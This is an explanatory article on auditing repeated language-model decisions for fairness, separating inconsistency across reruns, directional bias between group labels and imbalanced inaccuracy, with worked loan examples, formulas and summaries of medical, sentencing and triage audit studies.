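# Inconsistency, Bias and Imbalanced Inaccuracy as Separate Measures of Fairness in Repeated Model Decisions

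## Three ways a repeated decision can be unfair

A model that decides many similar cases, such as loan applications or criminal sentences, can treat people unfairly in three ways. It can be inconsistent, deciding the same case differently from one run to the next. It can show directional bias, meaning that it tends to favor or disfavor a group. It can also show imbalanced inaccuracy, making larger or more frequent errors for one group than for another. A model can have one of these faults without the other two, so an audit that measures only one can miss serious unfairness of another kind.

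Inconsistency is easier to study in a model than in a person. A judge who receives the same file twice will probably remember it, but a language model normally retains nothing between separate calls, so an auditor can ask it the same question a hundred times and compare the answers.

### Cases, labels and runs

An audit of repeated decisions fills in a table with five columns. A case is one set of facts to decide, such as a borrower's file. The group label is the attribute under test, here the borrower's sex. A run is one call to the model on one input, and the decision is the model's answer in that run. The recorded outcome is the result that the auditor treats as correct. For an invented loan model, part of the table might look like this:

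| Case | Group label | Run | Decision | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | man | 1 | approve | repaid |
| 17 | man | 2 | refuse | repaid |
| 17 | woman | 1 | approve | repaid |
| 17 | woman | 2 | approve | repaid |
| 18 | man | 1 | refuse | defaulted |

The top two rows differ only in run number, yet their decisions differ. The rerun disagreement is the probability that two runs on an identical input give different decisions. The rows for case 17 as a woman are its counterfactual version, the same file with only the group label changed. The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes between the two versions. The directional bias is the average difference in decisions between them, with a sign that shows which label the changes favour overall. Comparing the decision column with the outcome column identifies errors, such as the refusal in the second row, where the borrower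 repaid.

Each input has a decision probability, p, which is the share of runs in which the model would give the positive decision. A single run gives only a yes or a no, so an auditor has to run the same input many times to estimate p.

The outcome column needs more care than the other four. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a test has to use old loans that were granted. In sentencing, the recorded outcome is usually the term a human judge imposed, so an "error" is a departure from that judge's decision, which may have been wrong. The counterfactual version also takes its outcome from the original file, on the assumption that the label does not affect the right answer.

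### Three loan models

Suppose a lender tests three models on 100 old loans. Borrowers repaid 50 of them and defaulted on the other 50. The lender gives each model two versions of every loan file, one labeled as a man's and one as a woman's, and runs each version many times.

Model A is inconsistent. It approves every good loan in 80% of runs and every bad loan in 20% of runs, whichever label the file has. Two runs on the same file therefore give different decisions with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. On average, it approves 50 of the 100 files under each label and gets 20 wrong.

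Model B always makes the same decision when it is given an unchanged file again, but it favours men. It approves all 50 good loans and 10 of the bad ones when the files carry a man's label, but only 40 of the good loans and none of the bad when they carry a woman's. The totals are 60 approvals with a man's label and 40 with a woman's, with 10 wrong decisions in each case.

Model C also gives the same answer every time. It approves 45 good loans and 5 bad ones for men, and 35 good loans and 15 bad ones for women. The model approves 50 loans under each label, but it makes 10 wrong decisions about men and 30 about women.

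| | Rerun disagreement | Approvals, men / women | Approval-rate gap | Wrong decisions, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32% | 50 / 50 | 0 | 20 / 20 |
| Model B | 0% | 60 / 40 | 20 points | 10 / 10 |
| Model C | 0% | 50 / 50 | 0 | 10 / 30 |

A lender who checks only the gap in approval rates will reject Model B and pass the other two. But Model A has a one-in-five chance of refusing a creditworthy applicant, and nothing in the files determines which applicants it refuses. Model C refuses 15 of the 50 good loans when the applicant is a woman and 5 when the applicant is a man. The gap does not reveal either problem, because Model A's contradictory decisions average out over many runs, and Model C's extra approvals of bad loans to women offset its extra refusals of good ones.

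Model B makes the same number of errors for men and women, but the errors are of different kinds. It lends to 10 men who default and turns away 10 women who would have repaid. An auditor who counted wrongful refusals separately would find a difference between the sexes there too.

The other simplification concerns the word "inconsistency". Suppose that whenever Model C approves a good loan for a woman, it would also approve it for a man, and whenever it approves a bad loan for a man, it would also approve it for a woman. Then changing the label changes its decision on 20 files, 10 in each direction. Model B also changes 20 decisions, all against women. Both models have a flip rate of 20% and a rerun disagreement of zero. Model A, compared on one run per label, would show a flip rate of about 32% even though the label has no effect on it.

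### Two meanings of "bias"

In everyday speech, a biased decision-maker favours one group over another. Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is off on average, whoever it concerns. In their newspaper essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) start from the everyday sense and then adopt the broader one, in which a bias is any predictable error that pushes judgement in a particular direction. Bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their variability. In their example, a bathroom scale is biased if its readings are too high on average, and noisy if it shows a different weight each time someone steps on it in quick succession.

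A model can have one kind of bias without the other. Model B approves 100 of the 200 versions it sees, and exactly 100 of those versions carry the outcome "repaid". Its 10 excess approvals for men offset its shortfall of 10 for women, so it is unbiased as an estimator of how many loans are good, but it discriminates against women. A model that approved 70 files under either label would treat the sexes equally but approve 20 too many loans per hundred. Kahneman and Sibony describe a similar case in which some of a company's recruiters favour men and others favour women. They point out that the company's hiring could be unbiased overall, although it would be noisy and would produce many bad choices. Individual candidates could still be rejected because their recruiter favoured the other sex.

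"Directional bias" here means the difference in approval rates between group labels. It equals one group's statistical bias, or average error, minus the other's. Model B's average error is +10 approvals per hundred for men and −10 for women, so its directional bias is 20 approvals per hundred. Both versions of a file share one recorded outcome, which cancels in the subtraction, so an auditor can measure directional bias without knowing who repaid.

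### From human noise to unequal error

Statisticians have long separated bias from scatter. *Noise*, the 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein about human judgement, did much to bring the distinction into discussions of fairness. An excerpt, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, uses the example of teams at a shooting range. One team's shots land in a tight cluster away from the bull's-eye, which is bias. Another team's shots scatter widely around the centre, which is noise. Someone looking at the back of the targets, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can't tell whether a tight cluster is on target but can still see the scatter, so noise can be measured even when the right answer is unknown or unknowable.

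Rerun disagreement can also be measured without outcome data. So can directional bias between groups, because it is the difference between the decisions two groups receive, not how far either group's decisions are from the correct ones. Only imbalanced inaccuracy requires outcome data, because measuring it means comparing each group's decisions with the correct ones.

The evidence that made noise look like an injustice came from courts. In a 1981 study that the essay describes, 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 written cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed on the same case by more than three and a half years on average. That figure measures disagreement between judges, whereas a model that gives different answers on reruns is more like one judge disagreeing with himself. Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise*, a summary of the book's main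 ideas, separates three components. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. Pattern noise, in many cases the largest component, arises because judges differ over which offences or defendants deserve harshness. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgement of the same case from day to day, with mood or fatigue. It can be large. For example, the book excerpt describes software developers who estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days, and their estimates differed by 71% on average.

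When one model replaces a bench of judges, level and pattern noise between judges disappear. Any bias the model has then affects every defendant, with no other judges to offset it. The only noise that can remain is occasion noise, where the same decider treats the same case differently at different times. In 2021 Sibony and Sunstein described algorithms as "noise-free", because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. That is true of a fixed scoring formula, but a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

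Bias and noise describe how a set of judgements misses its target, but neither by itself compares the size of the errors across groups. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models as sentencing judges, adds unequal error as a third measure alongside inconsistency and bias. The paper acknowledges that the idea already had names such as "accuracy equity". In its hypothetical example, the real prison term is 150 months for both men and women, but a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased because it gives women 100 months more than men, but its inaccuracy is balanced because it is off by 50 months for each sex.

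The reverse cannot arise from a single case with one answer per label, because equal sentences measured against the same real term have equal errors. It requires several cases, in which sentences that are too long offset others that are too short, as good and bad loans do in Model C. Hu and colleagues, who published the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use "inconsistency" to mean the flip rate, the share of cases whose sentence changes with the label, rather than disagreement between reruns.

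### Why a language model changes its answer

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers in one word and, at temperature 1, gives "approve" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06, and the rerun disagreement falls from 32% to about 11%. At temperature 2 they become about 0.67 and 0.33. Temperature 0 is a special case in which the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the disagreement disappears. When a model writes out reasoning before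 it decides, as many do, the decision probability depends on all the draws along the way, and one different word early on can change the rest of the reasoning and the decision.

In practice, temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 engineering report from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

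They trace the cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the answer to one request depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference is enough to change which one ranks higher. With calculations that did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. However, in a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26.

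A model can change its wording from run to run without changing its decision, but sometimes the decision changes too. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical agent, a language model that works through a patient's care in several steps, ten times on each of 16 invented patient histories. At the default settings, 8.7% of the pairs of runs disagreed about an action. One patient had blood and heart-trace results that point to a cardiac emergency, and the agent recommended intensive care in one run but not in another. At temperature 0, three of the four models that the researchers ran on local machines made the same decisions in every run, while a model on a vendor's servers did not. Varying server load would produce this pattern, but the experiment did not test for that cause.

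Anthropic tells developers, in the *Method* entry on temperature for one of its programming libraries, that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". On several current models, developers can no longer choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs them to remove the setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Sending a temperature to Claude Haiku 5.5 can produce an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and it has no effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Google Cloud instead directs developers to the model's thinking level and a fixed answer format for control over determinism. Auditors of these models therefore cannot rely on temperature to reduce randomness, and have to measure rerun disagreement at the settings they use.

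## Inconsistency when nothing in the input changes

An auditor who knows a model's decision probability, p, can calculate its rerun disagreement directly. Two independent runs disagree if the first approves and the second refuses, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the first refuses and the second approves, which is equally likely. Adding the two gives:

rerun disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

The result is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 50% when p is 0.5, so even a model that decides every file by coin toss repeats its decision half the time.

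Some decisions have more than two possible answers, such as the urgency level a hospital assigns to a new patient. Two runs agree if both give the same level, so the probability of agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities of the levels. Rerun disagreement is one minus that sum. If a model gives three levels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its rerun disagreement is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 54%. With two possible answers, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p).

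For a set of cases, the auditor calculates the rerun disagreement for each case and averages the results. The overall approval rate can't replace this average. Models A and C in the loan example both approve half of all files, but their rerun disagreements are 32% and zero.

### Other measures of the same variation

Studies of repeated runs report several other quantities, and the numbers are not interchangeable. For a yes/no decision they compare as follows:

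| p | Rerun disagreement | Share of runs with the rarer answer | Entropy (bits) | Chance that five runs are not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 20% | 0.72 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 10% | 0.47 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1% | 0.08 | 5% |

The easiest measure to compute is the share of runs that differ from the most common answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses it for language models that judge which of two texts is better and calls it the "flip rate", although the study changes no group labels. With three or more possible answers, this share doesn't show how the remaining runs divide. It is 40% both for answers split 60/40/0 and for answers split 60/20/20, but their rerun disagreements are 48% and 56%.

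Entropy, which Yagubyan also reports, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers. For yes/no decisions, it ranks cases in the same order as rerun disagreement. However, it is not a probability, so it is harder to explain to a loan applicant.

The last column depends on how many runs the auditor does. At p = 0.9, three runs fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, five runs 41% and ten runs 65%, while rerun disagreement stays at 18%. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, recommend rerun disagreement for this reason. They had two small language models work through 50 hospital-record tasks five times each, at two temperatures. In one model's runs at temperature 0.7, the orders it filed changed at least once in all 43 tasks where it filed any, but only 78% of pairs of runs differed.

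That study also shows that measured inconsistency depends heavily on what counts as the same decision. An "Orthopaedic surgical referral" in one run and an "Orthopedic surgery referral" in another are the same order if they share a procedure code. Counting the label's wording as part of the order would have raised the number of tasks with changing medical content from 0 to 10 out of 21 for one model at low temperature. Comparing only the benchmark's pass or fail mark would instead miss changes. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the orders changed but the mark stayed the same, nearly always a fail.

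When the output is a number, such as a prison term or a score, the natural measure of inconsistency is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same case. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that scores from model judges varied so much between runs that in the worst case they were almost arbitrary. The model judges in Yagubyan's study scored texts from 1 to 10 with a within-case standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the average gap of 0.19 to 0.36 points between the two texts being compared. Whether this variation changes a decision depends on the cut-off. With a pass mark of 7, scores that vary between 6.9 and 7.1 can change the decision, even though they vary less than scores between 8.1 and 8.9, which always pass.

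### Estimating disagreement from a few runs

In practice p is unknown. If k of the auditor's R runs came out positive, the obvious estimate of p is k/R. With 3 approvals in 10 runs, the estimated inconsistency is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. This estimate is too low on average because the calculation is equivalent to picking two of the ten runs at random with replacement. One time in ten, both picks are the same run, which always counts as agreement.

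The remedy is to count only pairs of different runs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 3 × 7 = 21 of them contain one approval and one refusal, so the estimate is 21/45, or 0.467. In general:

estimated rerun disagreement = k(R − k) ÷ [R(R − 1)/2]

This estimator is unbiased: its average over many repetitions of the audit would equal 2p(1 − p). With R runs, the naive version averages (R − 1)/R times that value, so it is 10% too low with ten runs and 50% too low with two.

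An unbiased estimate of rerun disagreement for a single case can exceed 0.5, the highest value the true disagreement can take. For example, five approvals in ten runs give 25/45, or 0.556. Capping such estimates at 0.5 would bias the average across cases downward, because they offset underestimates on other cases.

A small number of runs is most misleading when every answer is the same. A model that gives the rarer of two answers 10% of the time will still give five identical answers in 59% of five-run tests (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵). Even a model that gives the rarer answer 40% of the time will do so in 9% of them. An auditor needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an answer the model gives 10% of the time.

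Adding runs does not replace adding cases. Each of the ten runs appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and one hard case can contribute many disagreements. A confidence interval therefore has to treat the case as the unit of analysis. The usual method is the bootstrap, which redraws the list of cases at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average varies.

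### What varies from run to run

Rerun disagreement measures only how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same input again. Rewording the prompt or retraining the model introduces other kinds of variation, and low variation of one kind does not guarantee low variation of the others.

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, compared two of these sources. They gave models from five families forced choices, such as which of two groups to save from death. Repeating the same prompts changed how often a model chose one side by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Adding a short cue, such as a sentence stating the user's preference, changed it by 12 to 18 points. The cues carry an opinion, so they change more than the wording. Individual answers may also have changed more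 often between reruns than the small overall differences suggest, because a switch toward one group on one question can cancel a switch away from it on another.

Yagubyan tested wording more directly, with two prompts that asked for the same judgement in different words. Across ten questions and two judges, the majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 comparisons. Voting over reruns can't remove this difference, because each prompt has its own usual answer. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) retrained an older language model on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Pairs of the resulting models agreed on between 68% and 98% of predictions, depending on the task.

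Holding the input still is harder with agents, which look things up and act in several steps, because a live database or web page may change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend recording what each tool returned and replaying it. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws, doesn't stop a web page from changing. It can also hide the inconsistency an auditor wants to measure. With the seed fixed and everything else equal, five runs repeat the same draw and the measured disagreement falls to zero, even though a creditworthy applicant whom the model refuses under seed 42 might get the loan under seed 43.

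### Temperature 0 on a shared server

Thinking Machines found that the variation remaining at temperature 0 comes mainly from changes in the size of a server's batches. The company also argues against the popular explanation that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time. A server that received the same set of requests again would also return the same answers.

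*Same Patient, Different Order* includes a small experiment that isolates the effect of batching. The researchers tested two models on three medical prompts under two settings that make the model almost always pick the likeliest token, one with a fixed seed and one without. They ran each of the 12 combinations 20 times. When the server handled one request at a time, every combination gave 20 identical texts. When it handled other requests at the same time, 4 of the 12 gave two or three different texts. The answers to a prompt that asked only for a number from a patient's notes never varied, and the differing answers to a prompt about an urgent case all named the same action. This test did not show batching changing a medical decision.

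Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that answers at temperature 0 also changed with the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. Keeping more digits in the calculation made the answers much more consistent. Across the 12 set-ups they tested, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. People who run a model on their own machines can avoid much of this variation, for example by using the deterministic mode of the serving program SGLang, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Customers of commercial services usually cannot control the hardware or these settings.

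Temperature 0 would not be the right setting for every audit even if it were perfectly repeatable. Take a model that answers in one word and gives "approve" a probability of 0.55. At temperature 1 its rerun disagreement is 49.5%, and at temperature 0 it approves every time. If the lender uses temperature 1, an audit at temperature 0 would miss the inconsistency that applicants face.

### A medical agent run ten times

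*Instability Floors*, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, provides the fullest measurement of rerun disagreement in a fairness audit. They call this disagreement the "instability floor". An agent worked through 16 patient histories ten times each, making five calls to a language model per history and taking any test results from a fixed file. The histories cover triage, test ordering, medication and documentation. Four were early drafts, and the researchers wrote the other twelve to include a clear, an intermediate and a borderline case in each area.

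The researchers scored six yes/no actions. With 16 histories, 45 pairs of runs and six actions, that makes 4,320 comparisons, and 374 of them disagreed. For the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the results were:

| Action | Disagreeing pairs, of 720 | Rerun disagreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 16 | 2.2% | 0–6.7% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 18 | 2.5% | 0–6.2% |
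| Refer to another service | 54 | 7.5% | 0–16.7% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 55 | 7.6% | 0–17.1% |
| Admit to hospital | 102 | 14.2% | 5.1–24.2% |
| Advise caution over controlled substances | 129 | 17.9% | 6.4–29.6% |
| All six | 374 of 4,320 | 8.7% | 5.6–11.7% |

The prompt gave the model no criteria for controlled-substance caution, so different runs may have interpreted the question differently. This may explain why that action has the highest figure in this ranking. Without it, the overall figure is 6.8%.

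Part of the difference between actions comes from how common they are. The agent recommended intensive care in 14% of runs. A model that did so at random at the same rate, whatever the patient's condition, would disagree with itself 24% of the time. The agent disagreed with itself 2.2% of the time, about a tenth of that rate. It admitted patients in 64% of runs, for which the random disagreement rate is 46%. Its actual rate was 14.2%, nearly a third of the random one, so admission is less stable than intensive care even after allowing for frequency. Raw agreement hides such differences. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) criticize how developers validate model judges on similar grounds. Exact-match agreement does not correct for chance, so it overstates how well a judge can tell good answers from bad.

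The average of 8.7% also describes hardly any individual decision. Of the 96 combinations of patient and action, 75 came out the same in all ten runs. The other 21 account for every disagreement, and among them about 40% of pairs disagreed, not far from a coin toss. (Some of the 75 may be less stable than they look, since a combination with a 10% minority answer stays unanimous through ten runs 35% of the time.)

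Across five other models run on the same histories, the overall figure ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. Those two are the smallest models of known size in the group, so size does not explain the range. The models also differed in which actions were unstable. Mistral 7B's referral decisions never changed between runs, while Phi-3 Mini's differed in 44% of referral pairs. However, each model ran at its supplier's default settings, so some of these differences may come from the settings rather than the models.

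Lowering the temperature to 0 greatly reduced inconsistency where the researchers could set it. Inconsistency in Phi-3 Mini, the only local model that still varied at temperature 0, fell from 23.8% to 2.7% on the histories with complete data. For a model hosted by the company Groq, it fell from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4% at temperature 0. During the run at temperature 0, Groq returned 48 different system fingerprints, which are labels for the server's configuration, across 400 calls. This suggests that the system changed while the model's name stayed the same, although it doesn't show which change altered a decision.

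Sixteen histories is a small sample, and small samples can mislead. An earlier version of the study with four histories gave an overall figure of 13.6% and suggested that two of the six actions never changed. The researchers consider even the result from sixteen unsettled. They could neither confirm the identity of the two Claude models nor see their sampling settings. The agent also had none of the safeguards a hospital would add, and a difference in an early step could carry over into later ones. The percentages therefore apply only to these models on these histories, and an auditor of another system has to measure that system's inconsistency separately.

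Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a procedure for doing so:

1. Run every version under comparison several times on the same cases, in a shuffled order, and record the time of each run. Change nothing within a version.
2. Report rerun disagreement separately for each action.
3. Put each flip rate next to the rerun disagreement of both versions, because a label with no effect still produces a flip rate of that size. Test for a consistent direction separately, and use repeated runs for any claim about a single case.
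4. State the sampling settings, and audit at the settings that the deployed system uses.

Ten runs on one version of 16 cases took 800 model calls. The researchers advise repeating the exercise whenever the model may have changed, since vendors can update a hosted model without changing its name.

### How many runs make a reliable majority

A lender or hospital that finds too much disagreement can run each case several times and follow the majority. In the medical study, voting over three runs reduced the main model's disagreement from 8.7% to 6.3%. Voting over five runs reduced it to 5.3%, a 39% reduction (95% interval 18% to 64%) for five times the computation. Among the four local models, the reduction ranged from 8% to 47%.

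Voting achieves so little because it works best when reruns already mostly agree. At p = 0.9, a vote of five cuts rerun disagreement from 18% to under 2%. At p = 0.6, it only cuts disagreement from 48% to 43%, and at p = 0.5 it has no effect. Most of the medical agent's disagreement came from combinations with p in or near that middle range.

Yagubyan estimated how many repeated trials are enough to identify a model's majority verdict. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each compared 29 pairs of texts 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on the same pair. Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of trials from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took 3 trials, and reaching 95% took 11.

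The figure of 11 is an average over very different questions. For the 14 questions on which the judges were steady, 3 trials were enough for 95%. For the other 15, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. Simple probability gives the same pattern. A 95% chance that the majority answer is the model's usual one takes 3 runs if each run has a 0.9 probability of giving that answer, 15 if the probability is 0.7, and about 65 if it is 0.6. Yagubyan therefore suggests a first pass of 5 to 10 trials to find the contested questions, then 20 to 50 trials on those alone.

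The measured inconsistency is probably higher because Yagubyan chose texts of similar quality and shuffled which one the judge saw first. Some verdicts may therefore have changed because the judge favored the first or second position, which repeating the same input would not reveal.

### Consistent and wrong

The 50-trial majority in Yagubyan's study is the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Taking the majority of more votes makes a model's result more likely to match its usual verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

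In the hospital-record experiment in *Same Patient, Different Order*, one model at the lower temperature was perfectly consistent but always wrong on the ten tasks that asked the agent to record a measurement in a patient's file. Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B attempted each of these tasks five times. At that temperature, each model filed the same entry every time it repeated a task, while Qwen3 4B passed all 50 attempts and Llama 3.1 8B failed all 50.

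## Inconsistency when only the group label changes

Suppose an auditor runs 100 loan files once under each group label, and the decision changes on 26 of them when "man" is replaced with "woman", a flip rate of 26%. If the model gives different answers to an identical file, some of those decisions would have changed even with the same label. The flip rate therefore combines the effect of the label with ordinary rerun disagreement, so the auditor can't conclude that sex decided the outcome for all 26 applicants.

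### How the two parts add up

Take a single loan file. The model approves it with probability p₁ under the first label and p₂ under the second. One run of each version gives different decisions if the first approves and the second refuses, or the other way round:

expected flip rate = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

The rerun disagreement is 2p₁(1 − p₁) under the first label and 2p₂(1 − p₂) under the second. The average of the two is:

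average rerun disagreement = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂²

Subtracting this from the expected flip rate leaves p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂², which is (p₂ − p₁)². Therefore:

expected flip rate = average rerun disagreement + (p₂ − p₁)²

Bellibatlu and colleagues derive this identity in *Instability Floors*, assuming that the two runs are independent. For a set of cases, the auditor averages each term. If a decision has more than two possible answers, the last term becomes half the sum of the squared shifts in the answers' probabilities.

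When the label has no effect, the last term is zero and the expected flip rate equals the rerun disagreement, so Model A in the loan example has a flip rate of about 32% even though it ignores the applicant's sex. Any effect of the label adds only its square to the flip rate. A shift of 10 percentage points in the decision probability adds one point, and a shift of 3 points adds less than a tenth of a point.

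### Real effects that the flip rate hides

Suppose the auditor treats the man's version as the reference. In each row below, changing the label moves the approval probability by 10 points.

| Approval probability, man → woman | Rerun disagreement, man | Rerun disagreement, woman | Average | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.6 | 50% | 48% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.8 → 0.9 | 32% | 18% | 25% | 26% |
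| 0.8 → 0.7 | 32% | 42% | 37% | 38% |

An auditor who reruns only the man's version will miss the effect in the first row, because the flip rate and the reference's rerun disagreement are both 50%. In the second row, the flip rate is 6 points below the reference's rerun disagreement, so the label may seem to make the model more consistent. In the third row, an effect of the same size in the opposite direction puts the flip rate 6 points above it. The gap equals the shift multiplied by (1 − 2p₁), so it depends on how close the reference is to 0.5 as well as on the label's effect.

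A flip rate within the noise is therefore not evidence of fairness. Rerun disagreement measured under both labels is the right baseline, but the flip rate exceeds it by only one percentage point. If every file had the probabilities in the second row, the auditor would need about 7,700 files for that excess to reach two standard errors, even if the rerun disagreement were known exactly. With a signed test, which records the direction of each change, the auditor would need about 100 files.

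One advantage of the flip rate over a signed average is that opposite effects do not cancel, because their squares are all positive. This is why Model C has a flip rate of 20% but no gap in approvals.

An audit at temperature 0 can also exaggerate or hide the label's effect. Suppose a model answers in one word. If the label moves its approval probability at temperature 1 from 0.45 to 0.55, the decision at temperature 0 flips every time. If the label moves the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the decision never flips, although the label would reduce an applicant's chance of refusal from 40% to 10% at a lender that uses temperature 1.

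### Rerunning both versions

Auditors have several ways to separate a label's effect from other causes of a changed decision, and each accounts for different causes:

| Control | Accounts for | Does not account for |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun both versions | Random draws and server variation | Sensitivity to wording |
| Use the same seed for both versions | Random draws, mainly in short answers | Server variation, sensitivity to wording |
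| Change a word or detail that should not matter | Random draws, server variation and general sensitivity to wording | Other associations of the particular name or label |
| Reverse the order of the possible answers | Preference for a position | Random draws, unless the auditor also repeats the runs |

The most direct control is to run both versions many times. Suppose a model approves a file in 8 of 10 runs with a man's label and in 9 of 10 with a woman's. Pairing every run of one version with every run of the other gives 100 pairs, of which 26 differ. Within each version, 16 of the 45 pairs of runs differ for the man's label and 9 of 45 for the woman's, an average of 27.8%. The estimated excess is therefore 26% minus 27.8%, or −1.8 points. An estimate from ten runs can be negative even though the true excess, the square of the difference between the two approval probabilities, cannot. The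 auditor has to average the estimates over many cases to get a reliable figure.

This control only works if the repeated input is identical. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a medical agent four patient histories under several patient descriptions, one run each, and repeated the reference description as a check. They scored six actions per history, or 24 decisions for each description. The repeat changed five of the 24. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed six, which would have looked like an effect of race, sex or insurance without the repeat. The researchers then noticed that they had reworded one prompt in the reference version after the agent declined their first request. The difference in wording may therefore have caused some of the five changes.

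Larger audits often measure rerun disagreement on one model and apply the result to others. In *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), five models assigned urgency levels to emergency patients, using 9,346 pairs of descriptions based on hospital records. The descriptions in each pair differed in the patient's gender and first name. Flip rates ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. When one model processed 500 descriptions twice, only 0.4% of the urgency levels changed.

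A second check supports the conclusion that the label affected Gemini 3 Flash's decisions. Its flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5% when the researchers removed names, ages and genders from the descriptions. The evidence is weaker for Nemotron. Rerun disagreement varied more than ninefold across the models in *Instability Floors*, so the 0.4% measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another. Nemotron's changes also went almost equally in both directions, as they would if rerun disagreement alone caused them.

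### Using the same random draws

An auditor can try to remove the random variation, rather than measure it, by giving both versions the same seed so that the software uses the same random numbers for each. To choose a token, the software can divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then picks the token whose interval contains the random number.

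Suppose "approve" covers the interval from 0 to 0.8 in the man's version and from 0 to 0.9 in the woman's. With a shared random number, the decisions differ only if the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9. The expected flip rate is then 10%, the size of the label's effect, compared with 26% when each version gets its own random number. If the label had no effect, the flip rate with a shared number would be zero.

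Using the same random number for both draws works less well for longer answers. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) calculates how often this method picks the same token from two sets of probabilities that overlap by 82%. Agreement ranged from 63% down to 0.4%, depending on the number of possible tokens and how evenly the probability was spread among them. Agreement falls because each token is assigned an interval of random numbers, and a small change in one token's probability shifts the intervals of all the tokens listed after it. The best possible method would agree 82% of the time, but it requires both sets of probabilities when the token is drawn. Once one token differs, the two answers also continue from different text.

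Other ways of sharing randomness order the tokens differently or don't use intervals. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the random values from the original text and keeps the original token unless another token has become more likely relative to it.

A later audit shows how much seeds help in practice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave four small models six written cases of acute pain at temperature 0.7. Each case came in eight versions, covering four races and two sexes, and the researchers compared seven of them with the version describing a White man. These are the shares of pairs in which the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed:

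| Model | Same version, different seeds | Label changed, different seeds | Label changed, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
| qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
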